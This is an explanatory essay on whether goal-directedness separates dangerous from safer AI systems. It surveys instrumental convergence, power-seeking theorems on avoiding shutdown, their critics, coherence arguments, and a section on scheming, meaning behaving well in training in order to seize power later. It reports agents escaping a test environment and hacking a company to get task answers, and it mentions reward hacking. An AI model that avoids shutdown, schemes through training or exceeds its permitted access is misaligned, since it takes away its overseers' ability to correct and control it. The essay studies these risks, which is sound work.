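# Is goal-directedness a useful dividing line for AI safety?

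## What is a goal-directed AI, and why divide systems this way?

In AI safety research, a system is goal-directed if steering towards some outcome explains its behaviour well, and if it changes its actions when circumstances change in order to still reach that outcome. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes this more briefly as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires consciousness or desire. Much writing on AI risk treats capable goal-directed systems as the dangerous ones, and treats systems that only answer questions, make predictions or carry out a fixed procedure as safer.

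### Four systems and an obstacle

Under this definition, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it responds when circumstances change, so the quickest way to see which systems qualify is to put an obstacle in their way.

In a 2012 critique of an AI risk organisation, excerpted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes how a route planner such as Google Maps works. The planner scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If a flood closes a bridge on that route and the closure reaches the planner's data, every route over the bridge scores worse and the planner displays a different one. Otherwise, it keeps displaying the flooded road. In both cases the planner only displays a route, which the driver can ignore.

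A Go engine copes with obstacles far more thoroughly, though only on the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which follows many possible continuations before each move, estimates who would win from the resulting positions, and plays the move that its search visited most. When an opponent cuts off a group of its stones, the next search starts from the new position, and the engine may well abandon the group and win elsewhere. But its only options are legal moves in Go, so it can't stop someone from unplugging the computer, even though that would also keep it from winning.

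The third system is a predictor, which engineers train to estimate how likely something is, not to bring anything about. The usual example is a language model that answers questions by producing a likely continuation of the text. If someone asks it for the population of a village that appears nowhere in its training data, it cannot look the number up and will output whatever words plausibly come next, perhaps "I don't know" or an invented figure.

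An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in some environment with little human direction between steps. In a coding agent, ordinary software called a scaffold sends the task to a language model, runs whatever command the model outputs, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. If a program fails because a library is missing, the error message becomes part of the input, and the next command typically installs the library or rewrites the program to work without it. Agents can go much further than this to complete a task. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assigned task.

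A predictor can become an agent with little change. AISafety.info, an introductory site, points out that a good planning tool becomes an agent once somebody instructs it to keep proposing actions that make a goal more likely and to carry them out. But "AI agent" describes how people have set a system up, while "goal-directed" describes how coherent its behaviour is. A coding agent that repeats one failing command until its budget runs out is still an agent, but it is not very goal-directed.

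### Choosing by consequences

One way to get past obstacles is consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing an action by predicting the results of each option and comparing them. (This is distinct from the ethical theory called consequentialism.) *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a traveller who goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford later, not because they like airports.

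A driver choosing a route can illustrate the procedure's four steps. She lists two options, the motorway and a back road. She predicts that the motorway will take 25 minutes on four days in five and 60 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam, while the back road will always take 35. She compares the averages, 32 minutes against 35, and acts by taking the motorway. Then she hears of roadworks that raise the chance of a jam to one half. The motorway's average rises to 42.5 minutes, so she follows the same procedure and takes the back road, although nobody gave her a rule about roadworks.

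A driver who knows only that 25 minutes beats 35, and 35 beats 60, can't tell whether a gamble between 25 and 60 is better than a certain 35. A utility function makes that comparison possible by assigning numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories of events, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. An expected utility maximiser is a system that picks the option whose utility, averaged over what might happen, is highest. In the example, utility is the travel time with a minus sign in front.

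The route planner performs the first three steps and leaves the fourth to the driver. Karnofsky based his 2012 proposal for "tool AI" on this division of work. A tool AI gives people information or plans and leaves it to them to act.

Reasoning about consequences matters more for safety when it covers a wider range of options and results. A chess program that searches far ahead reasons about consequences only within chess. People link domains together. In Arbital's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game, in order to win a tournament, collect the prize money, and rent a car to fetch milk from the supermarket. A coding agent is closer to people in this respect than a Go engine is, because a command typed into a computer can send an email or spend money. According to the same entry, such a system would be hard to restrain by forbidding particular actions, because when one way to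 reach an outcome is blocked, the next-best way is often a very similar one that nobody thought to block.

A system that follows fixed rules can behave exactly like one that pursues a goal until its situation changes. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through possible continuations for the best move and one that looks up its move in a giant table covering every position. They play identically under the normal rules. If somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still unbeatable, but the table player keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that when people attribute a goal to a system, they are predicting how it will behave in situations it hasn't met before. For AI risk, the situation of most interest is a person trying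 to switch the system off, when two systems that had behaved alike could act very differently.

Shah gives counterexamples in both directions to the idea that "goal-directed" simply means "reasons by consequences". Many humans are goal-directed without having an explicit goal stored in the brain that they can consult, while a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A isn't pursuing a goal in any meaningful sense. Formal definitions have to account for both cases.

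### Prediction and reinforcement

Engineers build most current AI systems by training neural networks, rather than by writing rules or explicit searches. The kind of training matters to almost every argument about goals. Go offers an unusually clean comparison, because AlphaGo's designers trained one network to imitate human moves, trained a copy of it further on whether it won or lost, and measured the difference.

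Silver and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human Go players. They showed it 30 million positions from human games and adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the human's move more probable each time. The network learned to predict 57.0% of expert moves in positions it had not seen. A language model can be trained in the same way to predict the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, software picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The training score does not depend on how the text will affect its readers.

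A system can predict expert moves well without playing well. *Training AlphaGo's Policy Network*, an account of training a similar Go network, gives an example. Professionals usually answer close to the previous move, so the network predicted well by favouring nearby points, but it missed the moments when a strong player plays elsewhere on the board.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when its results score well. A copy of the imitator played against earlier versions of itself, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. Write p(a|s) for the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and z for the result of the game. The two training rules are then almost the same:

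- imitation: change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ weights
- reinforcement: change in weights ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ weights

In the imitation rule, a is the move a human chose. In the reinforcement rule, a is the network's own move, and the factor z makes that move more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. A copy of the imitation network, retrained with the reinforcement rule, beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

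The game-playing network chooses its moves without looking ahead. It is a policy, a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation it may meet, and it goes straight from a position to a move. It learned its moves because similar ones led to wins, but it doesn't have to forecast a win when it plays. Arbital calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist" and gives the example of a program that has learned the video game Pong and may only be repeating what won before. Its other example is natural selection, which shaped bodies around reproduction as if by foresight but did not immediately adjust when humans began using birth control. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a system that seems to pursue a goal as long as conditions hold, and conditions have to change before we can find out how closely its behavior resembles goal pursuit.

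Adding explicit look-ahead makes a Go program much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, from random play with no human games. Its network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With search added, the same network rated 5,185. During training, the search found better moves than the network did alone, and the designers repeatedly trained the network to reproduce them. The network therefore learned to make by habit some choices that had first required reasoning about consequences, so the two are harder to separate in a trained system than in theory.

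Systems that imitate people are also hard to classify. If a language model is asked to continue a story in which a burglar finds the front door locked, the burglar will probably try the window. The model has only predicted text, but the people it predicts make plans, and Arbital infers that an AI imitating a human planner must represent the planning somewhere inside itself.

Developers of today's language models generally follow the same order as AlphaGo, training the model first on prediction and then by reinforcement learning on scored answers and tasks. A coding agent therefore combines a model trained in both ways with a scaffold. When the score doesn't match what the developers meant to measure, reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that earns a high score in a way they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

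### Why writers drew the line

Early writers on AI risk rarely discussed such differences. They pictured a superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, that maximised a utility function over the long term. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that authors "simply assumed" a central utility function, and cited a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro that defined artificial intelligence as having goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) likewise found that studies of the subject had typically assumed a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

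Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, explained how the assumption that an AI would have a long-term goal went unnoticed. Writers rarely stated it, but they drew inferences that depended on it, and readers who followed the inferences absorbed the assumption too. Economists and decision theorists have also long modelled rational agents as expected utility maximisers, which makes it easy to reason that a superintelligent system must be rational and must therefore maximise expected utility. Shah himself had entered the field thinking that the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, and had trouble imagining any other way to pose it.

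Shah thought it quite likely that developers would build goal-directed systems by default, because such systems are economically efficient, but he argued that developers have a choice. If intelligence does not force a system to have goals, researchers can look for designs that do the same work without them, such as an assistant that interprets instructions with common sense, or a collection of services that each handle a short, bounded job. He did not know how to build such systems, but he said nobody knew enough to rule them out. Wei Dai, another writer on the subject, replied that he was about equally pessimistic about both approaches, partly because competition might push the alternatives back towards goal-directedness. Grace's 2021 essay disputes Shah's claim that intelligence and coherence do not by themselves lead to goals.

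Once the premise was explicit, the dividing line had two uses. It identifies which systems the classic arguments cover, and it points to a kind of system they might not apply to. Policymakers have a separate reason to want such a distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Correctly sorting systems by how they operate, before any has done harm, would ease that dilemma.

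### What a useful line would have to do

That "if" comes down to four requirements.

1. The arguments for danger must depend on the line. One well-known argument is that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and to stay switched on, since both help with many different goals. (Such aims are called instrumental subgoals.) The argument has no grip on a table of tic-tac-toe moves. If other routes to catastrophe run just as well through systems without goals, though, separating the two kinds removes only part of the risk.

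2. We must be able to tell which side a system is on. Programmers can read a route planner's code and find the scoring step. A trained network offers billions of weights and a record of behaviour, and Shah's two players show how little a record of ordinary behaviour may reveal. A usable test has to work before the rules change.

3. Capable and useful systems must exist on the safer side and stay there. A lookup table is easy to trust and will never design a drug. A predictor may be capable enough, but anyone with a scaffold can turn it into an agent in an afternoon, and many customers would pay for the result.

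4. Actual harm must follow the line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models running as chatbots. That is a real difference between two ways of deploying one model. But a system that obeys a malicious user is not misaligned in the way the classic arguments describe, with a goal of its own that its developers never intended, and a line drawn around goals could miss it.

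## Which arguments for AI danger depend on goals?

The best-known argument that depends on goals is about instrumental subgoals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits it to Stephen Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and researchers now usually call it "instrumental convergence". It has five steps:

1. A capable AI system has some final goal and chooses its actions for their effect on that goal.
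2. The goal could be almost anything, because intelligence by itself doesn't favour some goals over others.
3. For most final goals, the system is likelier to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its own abilities and gathers resources.
4. The system will therefore try to do these things.
5. It will go far enough, and be capable enough, to take control away from people.

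Bostrom calls the second step the orthogonality thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) illustrates the third step with Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Tarsney adds that changing a paperclip maximiser's goal to minimising paperclips would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it reason to prevent the change. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares such aims to fuel, which nearly all drivers stop for wherever they are going. On this account, a system can be dangerous even if it is merely indifferent to people.

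The first step introduces goal-directedness, and the third and fourth depend on it. The third requires a goal for the system to succeed at, and the fourth requires the system to do what would help it achieve that goal. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many versions of this step assume a system that optimises its goals roughly as an expected utility maximiser does, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

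The argument also supports the claim that alignment is hard. If power helps with nearly every useful goal, developers will struggle to find one that gives a system no reason to seek power.

### Counting final states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the vague phrase "most final goals" with something they could count. Their model is a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

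Suppose a system can move left or right. Moving left takes it to a permanent final state, A, which could represent being switched off. Moving right takes it to a junction, from which it can move to one of three other permanent final states, B, C or D. Suppose also that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the discount factor γ is so close to 1 that the one step spent at the junction hardly matters. The optimal policy then goes to whichever final state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, and three are reached by going right, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four.

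Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the system's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s, which the formula subtracts because the system is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

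The example works only if the system values later rewards. With γ = 0, only the next state counts, so the system compares the reward of A with the reward of the junction itself, and each is equally likely to be higher.

Random rewards are less essential. Any four different numbers, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders. The 10 lands on A in six of them and beyond the junction in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for systems that maximise their long-run average reward. If one set of long-run destinations contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so in such environments most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions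 favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

This proof covers less than the five-step argument. It applies only to optimal policies in finite environments that the system can observe fully. It also attaches rewards to states, so it doesn't directly cover a system that values whole histories, including the history in which it stops when told to. This distinction also matters for the coherence theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal systems would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so not every rearrangement of rewards is equally likely in practice.

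An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals directly with resources. As Tarsney describes it, they divide the world into regions, have the system allocate resources among them, and give rules for how resources used at one step produce more at the next. Those rules already include part of what makes resources worth having, so the theorem is more informative about resources than the junction is, but it depends more on the details of the world it models.

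### From optimal policies to trained systems

No trained system is optimal in a complicated environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the count doesn't require optimality. They consider any procedure that picks an outcome according to some adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Suppose every setting that makes the procedure choose A can be rearranged into n settings that make it choose something else, with no overlap between the rearranged settings. Then at least n times as many settings lead away from A as lead to it. At the junction, n is 3. They call such a procedure "retargetable".

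A procedure that picks a final state at random and then steers to it also qualifies, although it has no lasting preference for any state. The tendency comes from an ability to reach many outcomes, together with settings that determine which one, so a procedure that always goes to A does not qualify. Steering still matters, and Turner and Tadepalli distinguish driving to a randomly chosen destination from turning the wheel at random.

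Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with far more screens outside the first room than inside it. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the room under any of the rewards they consider, so switching between those rewards can't send it elsewhere. They expect a better explorer such as Go-Explore to be much more retargetable. Developers want training methods that can teach a system many different tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this flexibility will eventually lead to power-seeking. Their results don't make them worry about some systems, including those aligned with human interests and those whose settings change only their immediate actions, not the final outcome.

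The goals a system learns depend on its training, however. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals that fit a system's training. A goal fits if the system's behaviour in training would have been optimal for it. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end.

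Krakovna and Kramar then put the system in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Suppose a goal that fits the training makes shutdown the best choice. If the shutdown state swaps rewards with another state that the system can reach and keep returning to, the system does better by staying on, because it can repeatedly collect the reward it would have collected only once at shutdown. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is three in four, the same share as at the junction.

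The proof assumes that the system learns a goal, that every goal that fits its training is equally likely, that rewards are never negative and that the system is patient. It also assumes that the system cannot reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. This last assumption seems the most demanding, because it means that training has no bearing on the rewards the system now compares. The proof would not cover a system that practised obeying stop commands and could still return to the states where it practised. The result is therefore most informative about situations that developers failed to anticipate, but it gives little indication of how common those are.

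### More options, and when they compare

Tarsney tries to state the core of the argument without relying on a particular environment. He describes an option by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an expected utility maximiser with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger option extends the set of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, such a system is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a system that stays on can generally still do nothing and so get whatever it would have got by shutting down.

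Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the result may not apply to them. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice without some information about the goals. For example, a system might have two options that affect the chances of four outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

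- If one outcome is terrible (utility 0) and the rest are fine (utility 1), the first option is worth 1 and the second 5/6.
- If one outcome is wonderful (utility 1) and the rest are worthless (utility 0), the first option is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2.

Neither protection from the worst outcome nor a better chance at the best one simply gives a system more power. A system favors the protection if it is easily satisfied and the better chance if it is demanding.

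The prediction that AI systems will seek power is stronger when the power they could gain is closer to absolute. A system that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty could achieve almost any goal, so gaining that power might be worth even large risks. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative if future AI systems have many rivals, making it dangerous to seize power and impossible to gain total control. The theorems' relevance to AI therefore depends partly on how capable one system becomes relative to everyone else.

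### The step from useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow denies that the fourth step follows from the third. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk. Gallow also rejects the reply that such detours would have little downside for a superintelligent system. A downside is something the system doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about its desires, which the second step rules out.

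He then grants that the system's desires are random. These desires cover complete ways the world could go, including what the system does along the way, and the probabilities favour no world in advance. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. Among three or more, there is a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. When choices come in sequence, he finds two more biases, one towards keeping present desires and one towards steps that leave more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such.

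These even odds are compatible with the theorems, as the junction shows. A is as likely to beat each of B, C and D as to lose to it, yet going right is the better first move in three cases out of four, because three of the four complete plans begin that way. In an online reply to a reader, Gallow grants that an early step leading to more choices appears in more plans, but says that it also leaves more to chance, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

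*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that Gallow's analysis still supports part of the original argument, since he finds biases towards preserving desires and keeping options open. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Gallow refuted instrumental convergence altogether. A system that resists changes to its goals is hard to correct, even if it has no interest in resources. But a bias can be small. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, in *Philosophical Studies*, also disputes the claim about preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goals.

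### How much power, and at what price

Thorstad focuses on the fifth step. He separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many systems would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar objection. They note that countries seek power without obliterating every competitor, and that a country may give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

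Thorstad thinks the theorems don't fill this gap, because avoiding shutdown is catastrophic only if the system is already doing something catastrophic that people need to stop. Also, "power" in the theorems means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which a system could want for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

He also objects to the counting. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 30 final states and the junction still leads to three others, the highest of the 33 rewards will be in Dreamland 30 times out of 33. By the same reasoning, most systems would enter Dreamland. If defenders of the argument accept this, they have an easy fix for the danger. If they reply that the Dreamland states are too alike to receive separate random rewards, then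 the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

This objection succeeds against arguments that rest only on the number of states. It doesn't affect Tarsney's result about options that include everything the alternative offers, because such an option is at least as good under every utility function, however finely we divide the outcomes. But Tarsney concedes that real options rarely include everything their alternatives offer.

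Thorstad's last objection to the theorems is that we learn little about a system's actual goals by rearranging them. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with those preferences swapped would rob her, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad wouldn't, because his upbringing could not easily have produced the swapped preferences. The same might be true of an AI system that learns values reasonably well.

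Krakovna and Kramar come closest to an answer because they count only goals that fit training, but they assume that training has no influence on the new situation. The disagreement is therefore about how training generalises, which counting goals cannot settle. Thorstad thinks it generalises well enough to avoid extreme cases. He points out that language models show considerable moral understanding, and that GPT-4o, told that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours for research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the problem when asked about it. It is weaker evidence about what an agent does in the middle of a task, as the case of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face for answers suggests.

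Defenders can also reply that the fifth step matters even if it isn't probable. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He adds that we would most like to know how likely such a system is to seek power when it might fail and failure would leave it worse off, and that calculating this requires well-motivated assumptions about its goals. He doesn't defend the claim that alignment is hard, and says he is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument.

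### Why scheming needs a longer goal

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. The argument for it requires a premise beyond instrumental convergence, about how far into the future the system's goal extends. Instrumental convergence seems to explain only why the system would hide its goal, since, as Thorstad says, a system with the goal of disempowering people would hardly serve that goal by telling us.

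Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a game of Go, and training scores what happens within it. Suppose a system's goal differs from what its trainers want. Let g be what it achieves for its own goal during the episode by behaving well, and h what it would achieve by misbehaving at once. Let p be the extra chance, if it behaves well, of reaching a later opportunity with its goal intact, and L the value of that opportunity. Behaving well is then the better plan when

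g + pL > h

With g = 2, h = 5, p = 0.1 and L = 1,000, good behaviour is worth g + pL = 102 and misbehaviour is worth 5, so the system waits. If its goal ends with the episode, L is zero and good behaviour is worth only 2. The system then misbehaves during training, where its trainers have a chance to notice and correct it.

Patience within an episode isn't enough to make L positive. A Go engine may sacrifice stones for an advantage a hundred moves later, but it has no reason to lose today's game so that someone will let it play a more important one tomorrow. The high discount rates in the theorems make a system give weight to distant steps, but it is a separate assumption that those steps include anything after training. For p to be positive, the system must also recognise that it is in training, expect that training could change its goal, and see that good behaviour would help to prevent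 this.

It's not clear why a system would learn a goal that extends beyond what its trainers score, but training doesn't rule one out. "Finish this task" and "bring about as many finished tasks as possible, ever" could lead to the same behaviour in every training episode, so both could belong to Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals that fit the training. If developers could reliably keep a system to the first goal, it would lack this motive for scheming but still be goal-directed.

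### What each argument requires

Gallow's milk robot is goal-directed by any ordinary standard, because it would find another way to deliver the milk if a road closed. But it has no reason to gather resources, or to behave well now in order to have power next year. Each argument applies only to goal-directed systems that have further properties.

| Argument | What the system must have | A system that steers but falls outside it |
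|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence, steps 1 to 4 | A goal that more time or resources would serve at an acceptable cost, and enough knowledge of the world to see how to get them | A robot that only has to deliver milk as fast as possible |
| Turner and colleagues | An optimal policy, great patience, and rewards that nobody selected for safety | A system that looks only one step ahead |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The ability to reach many outcomes, and settings that determine which one | A system that heads for the same final state whatever its settings |
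| Krakovna and Kramar | A learned goal, patience, and a situation that training left entirely open | A system that can return from the new situation to states it met in training |
| Disempowerment of humanity, step 5 | A realistic chance of overwhelming power, and too little concern for people to outweigh it | A system that seeks influence but gives real weight to human welfare |
| Scheming | A goal that extends beyond the training episode, and an understanding of what training could do to it | A Go engine that plans only to the end of the game |

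## Does intelligence by itself make a system goal-directed?

Every argument in the last section assumes a system that already pursues a goal. If intelligence alone made systems goal-directed, all capable systems would meet that assumption, and goal-directedness would not distinguish one capable system from another. The main case for the view that intelligence is enough is a family of "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that a sufficiently intelligent system must behave as an expected utility maximiser, because any other way of choosing would needlessly leave it worse off by its own preferences.

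### Three cents for the same apple

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates the idea with fruit. Suppose a trader prefers a quince to an apple, a pear to a quince and an apple to a pear, and will pay a penny for each improvement. She starts with an apple and a dollar, then swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple. She now has an apple and 97 cents, and nothing in her preferences stops her from making the same trades again.

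Philosophers call this a money pump. The trader has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the apple) would have left her better off in one respect she cares about and worse off in none. A superintelligent system would presumably notice that it could be exploited this way and give up one of the three preferences, so that the fruits form a ranking. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) accepts this much because, if people could spot an exploitable inconsistency in a system far more intelligent than they are, the system could too.

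### What the theorem assumes

As with the driver's two routes, a ranking alone can't settle choices between gambles. The standard result here is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out its four assumptions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first, or both.
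- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give every outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Suppose someone with more orderly tastes than the trader likes apples best and quinces least. We can give an apple 1 and a quince 0. If she finds a pear exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a quince, the pear gets 0.7. These three numbers determine her preferences among the infinitely many possible lotteries over the three fruits. For example,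 a coin toss between an apple and a quince averages 0.5, so she would rather have the pear.

The averaging in expected utility comes from the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that an agent that violates the axiom can still rank lotteries consistently, but doesn't have to rank them by expected utility.

The theorem applies to an agent that already has preferences, and it places no limit on what they are about. In a comment on Grace's essay, Shah recalled that he used to hear people draw a much stronger conclusion from it. They argued that a superintelligent agent will be rational and therefore satisfy the axioms, so we can model it as an expected utility maximiser, which means it will pursue instrumental subgoals and kill us all.

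### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's objection is that we can model anything at all as an expected utility maximiser. Take any policy. Write h for the history so far, meaning everything that has happened up to now, and a for an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

If a utility function U assigns 1 to each action that a system's own policy picks, the system scores 1 at every step, and a system with any other policy scores less. Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. U assigns 1 to each twitch, so the robot maximises U perfectly. Nobody can run a money pump on the robot, because it has nothing that we would ordinarily call a preference.

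This robot lets anyone unplug it, whereas one that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to guard its power supply. The possibility of being unplugged calls for a small repair to the construction. Suppose the robot twitches ten times before somebody unplugs it, for a score of 10. A rival policy might skip the tenth twitch to prevent the unplugging and then twitch 90 more times, for a score of 99. If we instead give zero for every step from the first departure from the robot's actual behaviour onwards, the rival scores only 9 and the robot is the maximiser again.

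Every possible policy fits some utility function, so the fact that a particular system fits one is no evidence that the system has goals or is dangerous. Many writers worry that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Small errors become serious when the function encodes a broad goal and gets an important part of it wrong. If somebody writes a function like U and mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the only harm is a stubbed toe.

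A twitching robot doesn't sound intelligent. Shah thinks it could be, in principle. It might contain an accurate model of how the world will develop and of how to change it, and never use that model to choose an action. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but that is a claim about what people want from machines, and so it needs evidence about people. (The economic reasons for building agents come later.)

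Physical limits rule out some goalless systems but not all of them. A table that lists a random action for every possible history of observations could never exist, because with ten possible observations at each step, a hundred steps allow 10¹⁰⁰ histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a random number generator wired to a motor is also goalless, and it can be built small enough to fit in a toy.

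Shah makes one exception, for systems that contain an explicit utility function and maximise it. He expects these to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone can represent explicitly must be fairly simple.

### States of the world and whole histories

Shah's construction works because the utility function U depends on the whole history and on the action itself. It would fail if U could depend only on the state of the world at one moment.

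If the fruit trader's utility depends only on what she holds, her three swaps imply that she values an apple and 97 cents above an apple and a dollar. If she also prefers more money to less, no utility function of this kind fits her preferences, and she is incoherent. But if her utility can depend on the history of what she has held, perhaps she enjoys going from apple to quince to pear and back. Grace gives the more familiar example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. He ends up where he started with less money, but the airline has not exploited him, because he wanted the trip.

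The coherence argument therefore has some content when utility is defined over states, but not when it is defined over histories. We can't simply insist on states, though, because Shah points out that utility functions over snapshots of the world miss some of what we're interested in, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system would have one. For example, people care whether someone earned a fortune or stole it, which a snapshot of bank balances doesn't show. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states in their theorems, so they too start by assuming a system that cares how the world turns out.

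In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but looks for a way to exclude the artificial utility functions. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best or shortest way to predict it. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is just as accurate as one that models the whole world and looks up which action U rewards, and much shorter. With a chess program, it usually helps to ask what we would do if we wanted to win.

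Shah replied that many people without technical expertise, including some of his relatives, best predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the laptops want something, yet nobody expects a laptop to take over the world. We can mostly avoid this problem by measuring the length of the program instead of how convenient it is for a particular observer. But the proposal only defines goal-directedness, so it can't show that intelligent systems will be goal-directed. Fernandez thinks most systems more intelligent than us will be, but leaves the argument for another time.

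### A pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks Shah answers the wrong question. He shows that coherence doesn't logically imply goals, but the practical question is how coherence changes the probabilities of different behaviours. Coherence could leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely.

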